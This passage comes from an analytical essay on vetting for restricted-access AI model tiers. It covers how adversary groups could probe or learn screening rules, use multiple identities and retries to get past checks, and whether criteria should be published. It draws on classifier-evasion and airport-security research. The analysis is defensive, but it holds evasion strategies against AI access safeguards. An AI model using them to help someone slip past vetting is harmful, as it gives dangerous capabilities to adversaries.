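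A group can also exploit a predictable rule by making its applicants as different as possible. Suppose a company sorts applicants into 20 equally common types and always approves only one type. An applicant chosen at random has a 5% chance of approval, but a group that sends one applicant of each type is certain to get in. If each of the 20 applicants instead had an independent 5% chance, the group would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. This case most resembles Carnival Booth, where a varied group faces a fixed profile and needs only one member to get through.

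### Learning the rule itself

So far the group has only had to find someone who passes. If it could work out the screening rule, it could predict the decision on profiles it had never tried and choose the passing profile that is easiest to assemble. Computer scientists have studied how many attempts it takes to work out such a rule.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analyses an attacker who wants to get past a classifier such as a spam filter. The attacker starts with one item that passes and one that is blocked, and can submit any other item to see whether it passes. Each submission is one query. Changes to the attacker's preferred item make it less useful to them. A spammer, for example, wants to keep the words that sell the product. The attacker therefore looks for the most useful item that passes. For a vetted-access tier, an item would be an applicant profile and a query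 would be an application.

Some rules are very easy to learn. Suppose a company approves anyone who has all of certain features, such as an employer in security and a year-old account, and ignores everything else. Starting from a profile that passed, the group removes one feature at a time. A refusal means that the company requires the missing feature. Lowd and Meek show that this reveals the whole rule with one query per feature. With ten yes-or-no features, the group needs only ten more applications, even though there are 1,024 possible profiles.

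The criminal group in the opening example of five applicants had one approval and two possible explanations for it, the employer and the old account. Two more applications, each with only one of these features, would help to separate them:

| Security employer, new account | Other employer, old account | What the group would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | The employer matters |
| Refused | Approved | The old account matters |
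| Refused | Refused | The company requires both, or the first approval was a mistake |
| Approved | Approved | Either is enough, or neither matters |

The last two rows show the limits of such a small experiment. If a reviewer approved the original applicant by mistake, the group would wrongly conclude from two refusals that both features mattered, and would keep assembling profiles with both.

Many screeners instead give points for each feature and approve anyone whose total is high enough. Lowd and Meek call this a linear classifier. It approves an applicant when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *T*, where each *x* is a feature, each *w* is that feature's weight, and *T* is the threshold.

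When the features can take any value, an attacker can estimate how much weight each one carries in the score. They start with an application that fails and change its features one by one to match an application that passes. At some point the decision flips, which shows that the last feature they changed counts. They can then find the value at which it flips by repeatedly halving the range. For example, if a company refuses applicants with brand-new accounts but approves otherwise identical applicants whose accounts are 32 months old, five applications will locate the cut-off to within a month. Starting from an application right at the cut-off, the attacker can estimate the weight of each remaining feature from how much it must change to flip the decision. The easiest way to pass is then to change whichever feature adds the most points for the effort.

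Yes-or-no features are harder to learn, because the attacker can't adjust them gradually. A feature with a tiny weight may matter only when the others add up to almost exactly the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given feature can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of features grows.

An attacker can still find a good profile without learning such a rule. If every change matters equally to the attacker, Lowd and Meek's method always finds one that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a profile that passes and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. The number of queries grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*, instead of doubling with every added feature.

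In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended this result to a much broader family of rules, in which either the profiles that pass or the ones that fail form a convex set. A set is convex if every point on a straight line between two members also belongs to it. The number of queries needed to learn the full boundary of such a set can grow exponentially with the number of features. But if the difficulty of changing several features is the sum of the difficulties of changing each one, finding a passing profile that is nearly the easiest to adopt takes only polynomially many queries.

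The search starts at the profile the attacker would most like to use, which fails, and moves outwards along each feature in both directions. Suppose there are ten features, the failing profiles form the convex set, and the attacker already knows a passing profile at most 16 times as far from the preferred one as the nearest passing profile. The simplest version of the search then needs at most 100 queries (20 directions times five rounds of narrowing the distance) to find a passing profile within 10% of the minimum distance. No method can guarantee success in fewer than ten. The number of queries depends heavily on how the attacker combines changes to separate features into one distance. Nelson and colleagues also proved that if the attacker uses straight-line distance, the worst case again takes exponentially many queries.

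### Why applications are poor queries

These results suggest that a patient group could learn a simple vetting rule, but each query would be an application, which is much slower and more expensive than an email. Lowd and Meek tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Attackers who could add or remove any of 1,000 common words needed a median of 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 119,000 and 261,000. More than half of the disguised messages changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the decision, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

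At Anthropic's published times, each identity can get about 40 decisions a year on Defense Access, so one applicant would need 250 years to make 10,000 queries. This overstates the difficulty, because a company is unlikely to consider 1,000 features of each applicant, and Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries. But even 100 applications would take two and a half years under one name, or six months under five names.

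A group also cannot submit any profile it likes. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker's queries must be legitimate objects, such as actual emails, and that the attacker may not know all the features. This is a serious obstacle in vetting because features often come together, and the group may be unable to separate them to see which one counts. It may be able to find someone with a security job and a new account, but it cannot easily produce an accredited testing firm that has never had a client.

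What a group can learn also depends on who its members are. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who try to work out a hidden scoring rule from their peers' results, as loan applicants might from their friends' results. It proves that each community learns only the part of the rule that its own members' features reveal (formally, the projection of the true weights onto the space that those features span). If nobody in a group holds a particular accreditation, the group cannot learn from its results how much that accreditation is worth. The people in this model see their exact scores, so a group that sees only approvals and refusals would learn less from the same number of attempts.

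Human reviewers slow learning further because they are not perfectly consistent. If reviewers departed at random from the earlier ten-feature rule in 20% of cases, a group that tested each feature once would have only an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Testing each feature five times and going with the majority result would raise that chance to 55%, but would take 50 applications instead of ten.

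Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against inconsistent classifiers, and whether knowledge of a classifier that changes often would be "of any use tomorrow". For a vetted-access tier, the answer may depend on whether the group can run its tests at the same time. With ten applicants, it can test ten yes-or-no features at once, because each test starts from the same approved profile. If decisions come every two weeks, it would have all ten results in two weeks, although ten nearly identical applications might attract attention. It cannot speed up a search for a cut-off without using more applicants, because each step depends on the last decision. Five steps would take ten weeks, and the terms could change during that time. OpenAI recently changed the terms for its biology model three times in seven weeks.

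## Does probing always favour the adversary?

Probing does not always favour the adversary. A group that believes a discouraging probe result may give up an attack that would have succeeded. Overall security can also improve even if some attackers gain trusted status. Researchers developed both arguments for airports, where they hold under certain conditions. The arguments are weaker for AI access tiers, mainly because a refused applicant loses little and can often try again.

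### When bad news stops an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied to Carnival Booth with a small model of an attacker who has to get a weapon past airport screening. It has six parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Chance that the profile flags an actual attacker | 60% |
| *r* | Share of unflagged passengers chosen at random for enhanced screening | 0% |
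| *p*₁ | Chance that basic screening catches the attacker | 20% |
| *p*₂ | Chance that enhanced screening catches the attacker | 85% |
| *n* | Number of people the group could send | 1 |
| *T* | Deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the group still attacks | 25% |

An attacker who goes ahead gets through with probability:

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + [*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*](1 − *p*₂)

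The first part covers attackers who face only basic screening, and the second covers those who face enhanced screening. In the example this comes to 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 41%. That is above the 25% threshold, so a lone attacker who does not probe will attack.

Now suppose the attacker takes an unarmed trial flight first. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging them. If it does, they know that a real attack would face enhanced screening and have only a 15% chance of success, so they give up. If the profile does not flag them, they attack with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%, nine points lower than without the trial flight.

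| | Attack succeeds | Attacker is caught | Attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without probing | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| With probing | 32% | 8% | 60% |

The airport is safer if this attacker probes, but the attacker is also better off. Song and Zhuang (2015), in *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants*, show where a deterrence threshold can come from. In their model, an adversary gains a reward if approved and pays a penalty if caught. The adversary stays away once the chance of being caught reaches:

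reward ÷ (reward + penalty)

If success is worth three units and capture costs one, the adversary stays away when the chance of capture is 75% or more, which matches the 25% threshold in the airport example. Attacking without probing is then worth 0.41 × 3 − 0.59 × 1 = 0.64 units on average, and probing first is worth 0.32 × 3 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.88 units. The adversary gives up some successes but avoids many more captures. In this case probing helps both sides, because the airport suffers fewer successful attacks and the adversary's average payoff rises. An airport that counted only successful attacks would miss the adversary's gain.

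The result also depends on the threshold. Martonosi and Barnett's example uses only 25%, but the same figures give different answers for bolder or more cautious attackers, assuming that the trial flight is free:

| Deterrence threshold | Successful attack without probing | Successful attack with probing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0% | 32% |
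| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

A very bold attacker would go ahead even after learning that the profile flags them, so probing changes nothing. A cautious attacker who needs, for example, a 50% chance of success would not attack without a trial flight, because their chance is only 41%. Probing gives that attacker a 40% chance of learning that the profile does not flag them, and so makes possible an attack that would otherwise have been deterred. Learning that they are flagged prevents an attack only by someone who would have gone ahead without probing.

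### A second member changes the answer

If the profile flags one member of a group of two, the group can send the other, whereas a lone attacker has nobody else to send. If the profile flags each member independently, the chance that it flags both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the group has a 64% chance of finding a member who isn't flagged. The chance of a successful attack is 0.64 × 0.80 = 51%, compared with 41% without probing, so one extra person is enough to reverse the result.

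| Members who can probe | Chance of finding an unflagged member | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 78% | 63% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% |

Martonosi and Barnett anticipated this objection, pointing out that Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed an unlimited supply of terrorists whom the profile would flag independently of one another. This implies that the intelligence services cannot see connections between dangerous people. In the two-person example, if the profile always flagged both members or neither, the second member would add nothing and the chance of success would stay at 32%. Probing still reduces successful attacks if, having flagged the first member, the profile flags the second more than about 81% of the time. That would be hard to achieve with a system that works mainly from ticket purchases.

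For an AI company, the equivalent is linking, or recognising that several applications come from the same person or group. Without linking, a group of five has five chances to be approved. Linking applications well can reduce that to something closer to one.

### How much deterrence could matter

Deterrence can increase the benefit of a small improvement in screening. Martonosi and Barnett consider an airport that would stop 35% of attackers who tried to board. They assume that the minimum chance of success a group requires before it will attack is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. An attacker has a 65% chance of success, which deters the 20% of groups that require better odds, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. If the airport would stop 40% of attackers instead, an attacker's chance of success falls to 60%, which deters 30% of groups. The overall chance is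 then 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. The five-point improvement in screening reduces the chance of a successful attack by ten points, twice as much as it would without deterrence.

Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that their inputs are guesses. One earlier estimate put the chance of flagging a terrorist at 90% to 96%, but the profiling system flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on September 11, or 32%. They used 50%. They thought the threshold was even harder to estimate, because terrorists cannot be surveyed. Their model is good evidence that probing can backfire, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens at an airport.

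The doubling also depends on many groups having thresholds close to the current chance of success. If an AI company already refuses 95% of adversary applications, most of the adversaries it can still deter have low thresholds. Groups that needed at least a 50% chance of success would have stayed away long ago or found a way to improve their chances.

### What a refused applicant does next

An airport attacker whose probe goes badly can call off the attack. But applying to an AI access tier is already an attempt to get in, so a refused applicant has no later, more dangerous step to call off and can only decide whether to apply again.

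Anthropic and OpenAI both let at least some refused applicants try again, so an adversary could improve the application and resubmit it, or have a colleague apply. The adversary could also settle for a lower tier, use the public model, or look for a way around the vetting.

Song and Zhuang's rule shows how weak the deterrent is. If there is no penalty for being caught, the chance of rejection needed to keep an adversary away is reward ÷ reward, or 100%. Song and Zhuang also assume that adversaries do not mind waiting, which fits a group with several applications under way.

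Real applications, however, use up resources, mainly identities and evidence. An adversary who weighs costs against benefits will apply only if the chance of approval, multiplied by the value of access, exceeds the cost of the next application. Their deterrence threshold, the chance of approval at or below which they won't apply, is therefore the cost divided by the value.

Take the earlier example of a possible gap in the vetting. There is a 10% chance that the company approves 41% of applicants with the group's profile, and otherwise it approves 1%. Suppose that access is worth $30,000 to the group and each application costs $1,000, which gives a threshold of 3.3%. Each refusal makes a gap less likely and the next application less attractive:

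| Refusals so far | Chance that the next application passes | Expected value of applying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | $1,500 | Apply |
| 1 | 3.5% | $1,045 | Apply |
| 2 | 2.5% | $756 | Stop |

This group gives up after two refusals, and its chance of getting in before then is about 8%. If it had ignored the refusals and sent 20 applicants, its chance would have been 26%. Martonosi and Barnett's argument therefore holds for an AI tier if applications are expensive enough.

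If each application costs less than $300, the group never has a reason to stop, because a 1% chance of $30,000 is worth $300 even if the group is certain that there is no gap. Reapplying under the same identity with slightly better paperwork may well cost less than $300. A new company with a year of real trading history would probably cost much more, but only if the group cannot reuse it after a refusal.

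The value of access matters just as much, because refusals are most likely to discourage the adversaries with the least to gain. A thief who wants help with one break-in may give up quickly, while a government that wants a lasting capability might keep trying after 50 refusals.

### Can a trusted line help even if attackers join it?

The second argument accepts that some attackers will get into programmes that give trusted people lighter treatment. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette modelled such a programme for RAND in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2011). Travellers who apply and pass a background check get lighter screening at the airport, and the airport uses the effort it saves to screen everyone else more thoroughly. An attacker who passes the check has an easier route, but one who fails or never applies faces a harder one.

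To calculate the effect, the researchers needed to know how much an airport gains from extra screening. They borrowed a function from the mathematics of search, in which the chance of finding a weapon depends on the effort *s* spent looking for it:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*s*)

As screening effort increases, detection rises quickly at first and then levels off. If normal screening catches 60% of attackers, for example, halving the effort lowers the rate to about 37%, while increasing it by half raises the rate to about 75%. An airport therefore has to be careful about where it cuts screening.

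Their main example starts with 100 attackers a year and screening that catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. Suppose that travellers who make half of all trips apply to the programme. The background check stops 70% of attackers who apply, but also refuses 20% of honest applicants, so the trusted line handles 40% of trips. If the airport cuts screening in that line by three-quarters, it saves 30% of its total effort. Spreading this over the other 60% of trips gives each one 50% more screening. The airport then catches 91.1% of attackers in the public line, so if no attackers have joined the programme, 8.9 get through instead of 20.

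The researchers did not allow a cut of more than three-quarters, because attackers might trick or coerce an honest trusted traveller into carrying a weapon. They also tested a better check, which stops 90% of attackers and refuses 10% of honest applicants. The results depend heavily on how many attackers apply:

| Share of attackers who apply | Get through with the 70% check | Get through with the 90% check |
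|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| A quarter | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Half | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

Every figure is below 20, so the programme can improve security even if all the attackers apply. With the 70% check, 30 attackers would join the trusted line, but the airport would catch just enough of the other 70 to make up for it. The journal version, *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2012), likewise concludes that attackers' attempts to exploit the programme reduce its benefits but do not always eliminate them.

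These are the best results the airport could achieve if it knew how many attackers would apply and set its screening accordingly. With the 70% check and every attacker applying, the best cut in screening of trusted travellers is only about 16%. If the airport made the full 75% cut because it expected few attackers to apply, but all of them did, about 26 would get through, compared with 20 without the programme. Jackson and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend designs that do better than having no programme whatever the size of the cut. That requires a good background check, high public participation or few attackers among the applicants. If every attacker applies but the travellers who apply make only a tenth of trips, neither check brings the number below 20.

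Brad Templeton's blog post *The efficacy of trusted traveler programs* questions the smooth curve. Airports usually relax screening by dropping a particular step, such as scanning shoes, rather than by reducing it by a percentage, and an attacker who knows this can hide the weapon in a shoe. The curve would suit a programme in which trusted travellers simply had a lower chance of a random intensive search. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that real screening changes in discrete steps.

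AI tiers are closer to Templeton's shoe example. Anthropic publishes which kinds of work each tier covers, so an adversary can choose the tier that removes the obstacle they face. Knowing the average reduction in safeguards would do little to help the company estimate how much that adversary had gained.

### What retries do to a background check

Jackson and colleagues assume that rejection carries no penalty for an attacker. Someone who fails the check is "thrown back into the pool" and goes through the public line. They also assume that nobody applies twice. Each assumption is reasonable by itself in a simple model, but if rejection carries no penalty, the obvious response is to apply again. Templeton similarly argues that if there are no consequences for trying, a terrorist organisation can put all its recruits through the process and see who passes.

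If attempts are independent, a check that stops 70% of attackers who try once stops 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of those willing to try three times. A check that stops 90% on one attempt stops 73% over three.

| Attempts allowed | 70% check | 90% check | 99% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |

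To stop 90% of adversaries who each try three times, a check would have to stop about 96.5% at each attempt, so the false acceptance rate per application would have to fall from 10% to about 3.5%. A company that measures accuracy per application could easily miss this, because repeated attempts would not change the accuracy it measures.

Putting these figures back into the RAND model removes most of the benefit. If every attacker makes up to three attempts while honest travellers still apply once, about 66 of the 100 attackers would pass the 70% check and join the trusted line. Any cut in that line's screening would then let more attackers through than having no programme. With the 90% check, repeated attempts raise the lowest achievable number of attackers getting through from 13.3 to 18.6. An airport that had chosen the best cut for single attempts, about 68%, would let through 22.

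Retries also help honest applicants who were wrongly refused. If a check wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants at each attempt, and its errors are independent, it would refuse only 0.1% of those who tried up to three times. Whether that benefit justifies letting in more adversaries depends on how dangerous the tool is.

The independence assumption matters here too, because the same evidence will often produce the same answer. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, complained of retrying four or five times and getting the same response each time. This is one person's account, and the user suspected a bug, but it illustrates how retries under one identity can achieve nothing. If that is typical, such retries help neither adversaries nor honest users the system has misjudged.

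Suppose instead that the check always stops 60% of adversaries and has a 25% chance of stopping each of the others at any attempt. It still stops 70% at the first attempt, and it stops 61% at every one of three attempts, well above the 34% expected if attempts were independent. The damage from retries therefore depends on why the check fails. Retrying helps an adversary if reviewers are inconsistent, but it adds little if the check fails because the adversary has no suspicious history, since that adversary will probably pass the first time.

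Anthropic asks each organisation to submit a single application, so a group that wants several attempts at once needs several organisations. Each new identity gives its reviewers new facts to judge, and unless they link it to the earlier refusals, their decision will be closer to an independent one.

### Making a refusal cost something

Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to discourage attackers from applying to a trusted-traveller programme. In-person interviews would increase the perceived risk of discovery. Checking an applicant's social network would put other members of an attacker's group at risk too. The authorities could also arrest some of the attackers who applied and announce that their applications had exposed them. In simulations, arrests improved security slightly by removing attackers, but even a modest deterrent effect on other applicants improved it much more.

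A failed application is rarely proof of a crime, and an AI company cannot arrest anyone. But it can ask for a live selfie or make a refused company start again with new evidence. It can also record the identities behind applications that contained forged documents and refuse them in future. In Song and Zhuang's terms, losing an identity is a penalty. If that loss is a third as large as the value of access, a 75% chance of being caught is enough to deter an adversary, but without a penalty even a 99% chance is not.

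A penalty that also falls on honest applicants would be harder to justify. The penalty should therefore depend on what the company found, with a short wait for a missing document and a lasting bar for a forged one. The company would have to tell these cases apart, and it will sometimes get that wrong.

Thorough checks can also drive away honest applicants. In Song and Zhuang's model, honest applicants dislike waiting, and some give up when the queue grows. In one of their numerical examples, more screening first drives honest applicants away, then brings some back once it deters adversaries and shortens the queue, and finally drives them away again. That example has one potential adversary for every 12 honest applicants. In an AI tier with far fewer adversaries, deterring them would do almost nothing to shorten the queue, so slower reviews would mainly drive away honest customers. Anthropic's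 Red Team reviews are already running late without more thorough checks.

Deterrence can also push an adversary towards a route that is worse for the defender. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who avoids the trusted-traveller check and instead takes a job at the airport, where passing a modest background check may give access to secure areas with little screening. They count this as a loss for the programme even though it never approved the attacker.

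### Why an AI tier is not a trusted line

An adversary who passes the vetting for an AI tier gains a capability they may not have had before, because the company withholds it from other people. A trusted traveller gets only lighter screening, which gives an adversary a better chance of using a weapon they already have.

RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) also states that overall security can improve despite some compromised members only if the airport spends the savings on screening everyone else. If an airport with the 70% check made the full 75% cut but kept the money, and every attacker applied, about 34 would get through instead of 20.

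Vetting does not obviously free up staff time that an AI company could use to strengthen the safeguards on its public model. Vetting itself takes reviewers' time, and those safeguards are largely automatic, so assigning a reviewer to the public tier would not improve its classifiers in the way that an extra officer might improve a baggage search. Even if approved customers caused fewer false alarms, the company could use the time it saved for faster approvals or a new product.

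A tier can still protect the public. A company with only one set of safeguards has to make them loose enough for defenders to work. If it moves the defenders into a vetted tier, it can tighten the safeguards for everyone else. The benefit then comes from a stricter public model, much as RAND's came from a stricter public line.

An invented example shows how good the vetting would have to be. Suppose that with one set of safeguards, 20 of 100 adversaries get the harmful help they want. With a vetted tier, the company tightens the public model so that only 10% of the adversaries who use it succeed, but 90% of those who get into the tier do. If *A* is the share of adversaries whom the company eventually approves, the number who succeed is:

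10 + 80*A*

The tier reduces the total only if *A* is below 12.5%. If all 100 adversaries apply once and the check stops 90% of them, 18 succeed and the public is slightly safer. If they each make two independent attempts, 25 succeed and the tier increases the total. If the check stopped 99% of attempts, the tier would still reduce the total with up to 13 attempts per adversary. If the company left the public safeguards as they were, every approved adversary would add to the total, however good the check.

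This calculation, like RAND's, counts only adversaries. RAND's left out the convenience of a shorter search, but this one leaves out the main reason for having a tier, which is the work defenders do with it. A tier that let three more adversaries succeed could still be worthwhile if its other users fixed hundreds of serious flaws. That would depend on which flaws they fixed and what the three adversaries did.

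Approved users of AI tiers also differ from trusted travellers in that companies often watch them more closely. IAPS's proposed scheme for security researchers combined wider permissions with more logging and monitoring. OpenAI warns approved customers that it may still block, slow or reroute requests that look high-risk, and that its models may refuse some of them. If such measures halved the success rate of approved adversaries in the example, from 90% to 45%, the tier would reduce the total as long as the company approved fewer than about 29% of adversaries. A check that rejects 90% of adversaries on each attempt would stay below that limit if each adversary made three independent attempts, but not four.

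## Is it safer to keep the criteria secret?

Whether secrecy helps depends on the criterion. A company can usually publish a requirement that is hard to fake and can be checked easily, such as accreditation by a professional body, because knowing about it does not make it much easier to meet. Secrecy helps more with requirements that anyone could imitate, but only until somebody works them out. It also burdens honest applicants, who can't prepare for rules they don't know and may be unable to show that a refusal was a mistake.

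### The case for secrecy

Publishing the criteria can remove an adversary's need to probe. In the earlier example, a group used 40 experimental applications to find a recipe that passed 60% of the time. If the company had published that recipe, the group would have needed fewer than two applications per account, on average, from the start. Even a group that wanted just one account would have benefited.

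Detailed reasons for refusal have a similar effect. In an earlier example, it took five applications to find a secret cut-off for account age, but a refusal letter that gave the minimum age would reveal it after one.

Some criteria work only while they are secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives the example of a hideout used only by members of a gang. Police can identify members very accurately by watching the door, but if the gang finds out, it can meet elsewhere or invite outsiders to parties there. An AI company might similarly notice that many fraudulent applications share a turn of phrase. If the company published that clue, it would soon become useless because fraudulent applicants would stop using the phrase.

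### The case for openness

Secret rules tend to leak. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", partly because outsiders can often learn a rule from its results, though they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accurate decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected data from the public to try to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

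*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions that campaign and measures how much secrecy can harm the company itself. It uses 20,222 records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender, to simulate a bank that expects applicants to improve their figures and sets a stricter threshold to compensate. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, the bank's decisions were about nine percentage points less accurate than when applicants knew the rule. With 4,096 results to learn from, the gap was still about four points.

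The bank lost accuracy because good borrowers also had to change their details to meet the higher threshold, and many made the wrong changes. When applicants had little information, the bank refused roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved under an open rule. One applicant would have been approved on her true details, but she misjudged the rule from her contacts' results, changed her details and was refused. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made decisions more accurate.

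Outdated information can do similar damage. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, the decision-maker can make about ten times as many mistakes in the worst case as with an open rule. The model assumes the decision-maker finds out after each decision whether it was right, which an AI company often will not. But the problem is realistic, because AI companies often change the terms of their tiers.

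These studies count refusing a good applicant and approving a bad one as equally serious errors. A company guarding a dangerous capability might be willing to refuse several honest applicants to stop one adversary, so lower overall accuracy does not prove that secrecy makes vetted access less safe. The studies are better evidence that secrecy harms honest applicants.

Secrecy can also protect the company from criticism. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations may invoke the risk of manipulation to hide careless or biased decisions, and that they can publish error rates without helping anyone cheat. An adversary would learn little from an overall error rate. But a breakdown by type of applicant could show which type passes most often, so the company might do better to give the breakdown to an auditor instead of publishing it.

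### Why some criteria survive publication

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a requirement can separate two groups even when everyone knows about it. In its example, an employer cannot tell which applicants are productive. Productive workers are worth 2 units to the employer and the others are worth 1. Both groups can get an education, but an amount *y* costs productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*.

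Suppose the employer pays 2 units to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 unit to everyone else. Getting the education then raises a worker's pay by 1 unit. Less productive workers won't bother if *y*\* is more than 1, while productive workers will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. The requirement therefore separates the two groups whenever:

1 < *y*\* < 2

With an education requirement of 1.5, for example, education costs a productive worker 0.75 units and a less productive one 1.5 units. Raising the requirement to 1.9 would not separate the two groups any better, but it would cost every productive worker another 0.2 units. A company that asks honest applicants for more evidence than it needs similarly wastes their money.

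In Spence's example, both groups gain equally from higher pay, but an adversary may value access to an AI model far more than an honest customer does. A requirement therefore has to cost honest applicants less than access is worth to them, and cost adversaries more than access is worth to them. Suppose accreditation costs a genuine testing firm $5,000 and an adversary $40,000, because the adversary would first have to build a working business. If access is worth $20,000 to the firm and $30,000 to the adversary, only the firm will get accredited, even though both have read the rule.

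That only works if the company checks the certificate. Otherwise, the adversary could submit a $500 fake instead of spending $40,000 on a real one. Checking the issuer's own register prevents this. The number of accounts one accreditation can support also matters, because two accounts would be worth $60,000 to this adversary and would justify spending the $40,000. Anthropic asks that the name on the evidence match the organisation or person it is verifying, which should make it harder to reuse someone else's credential.

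Hardt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a published rule. In their model, an applicant gets 1 point for acceptance and −1 for refusal, so they change their features only if the change would lose them fewer than 2 points. One of their examples is a school that favours children from homes with many books. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

The company can respond by making its criteria stricter until faking is no longer profitable. Suppose genuine testing firms have completed at least three client projects, adversaries have completed none, and each convincing fake costs $5,000. If access is worth $30,000 to an adversary, requiring three projects fails, because the adversary can fake them for $15,000. Requiring six would raise the cost to $30,000 and leave no profit. But if each fake cost only $200, the company would have to require 150 projects,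 which would exclude nearly every genuine firm.

Cofone and Strandburg make the same point using the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Few people without that devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job, but many would volunteer for ten hours once. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that criteria that rarely lead to mistakes are usually hard to fake, so organisations should normally be able to disclose them.

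This presumption is risky when adversaries are rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 honest applicants and 10 adversaries, a company that approved everybody would be right 99% of the time. A criterion can therefore look very accurate and still stop none of the adversaries. The company should judge a criterion by how hard it would be for an adversary to meet.

### How common criteria compare

Checking an identity document can cost as little as $2, the starting price of a commercial service listed in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The cost of checking other evidence varies more. The table gives a rough judgement of five common criteria.

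| Criterion | Difficulty of faking | Checking it at the source | Value once public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Moderate, but a group can send a real member | Cheap, through a commercial service | Good evidence of who applied, little evidence of what they intend |
| Business registration | Low for a new company, higher for one with years of trading | Cheap where there is a public register | Small unless the company must have a history |
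| Professional accreditation | High | Cheap if the issuer publishes a list | Good evidence of skill |
| Publication record | High for a long record in respected journals, low for a few obscure papers | Easy to confirm that a paper exists, harder to judge it or confirm who wrote it | Depends on the quality and length of the record |
| Stated purpose | Almost none | Usually impossible, unless a client or employer confirms it | Very small |

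Accreditation does best, but it mainly shows competence. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a useful signal for one type of job but not another, because the difficulty of acquiring it may be related to one ability but not another. A skilled criminal may find a hacking exam as easy as a skilled defender does. The exam would then keep out incompetent adversaries, but those who passed would probably be more dangerous. Evidence of past work for identifiable clients is a better sign of honesty, since those clients had some chance to notice wrongdoing.

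Publication records are probably becoming less useful for vetting as AI makes plausible papers easier to produce. A company can compensate by relying on older work or by asking an author to confirm their identity through their institution.

A stated purpose is the weakest criterion, because an adversary can copy a good answer once they have seen one. Publishing a model answer would make the question useless for screening. Asking customers their purpose can still be worthwhile, since the company can later compare what they do with what they said they would do.

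None of these criteria can reliably identify an adversary with a clean past. People in aviation security had the same worry about what ASIS International's *Is It Really Possible to Trust Travelers?* calls the "clean-skin terrorist", a citizen or long-term resident without a criminal record. Secrecy would not solve that problem, because such a person may pass without faking anything.

### Revealing part of the rule

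A company can also publish some of its criteria and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sometimes leads to more accurate decisions than revealing everything, because it can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to pass too. For example, an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions.

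Suppose a company wants one particular kind of evidence out of four, and applicants can submit only one kind at a time. Access is worth $10,000 to every applicant. An honest firm can prepare any of the four for $3,000, while an adversary can fake any of them for $6,000. At first, applicants think each kind is equally likely to be the one the company wants.

| What the company reveals | Who applies if there is only one attempt | Who applies if there is no limit on attempts |
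|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | The honest firm |
| That it wants one of two kinds | The honest firm | Both |
| Exactly which kind it wants | Both | Both |

If applicants get only one attempt, the best policy is to narrow the choice to two options. Evidence with a 50% chance of success is worth $5,000 on average, which is enough to justify the honest firm's costs but not the adversary's. Total secrecy would halve that value to $2,500 and deter the honest firm too.

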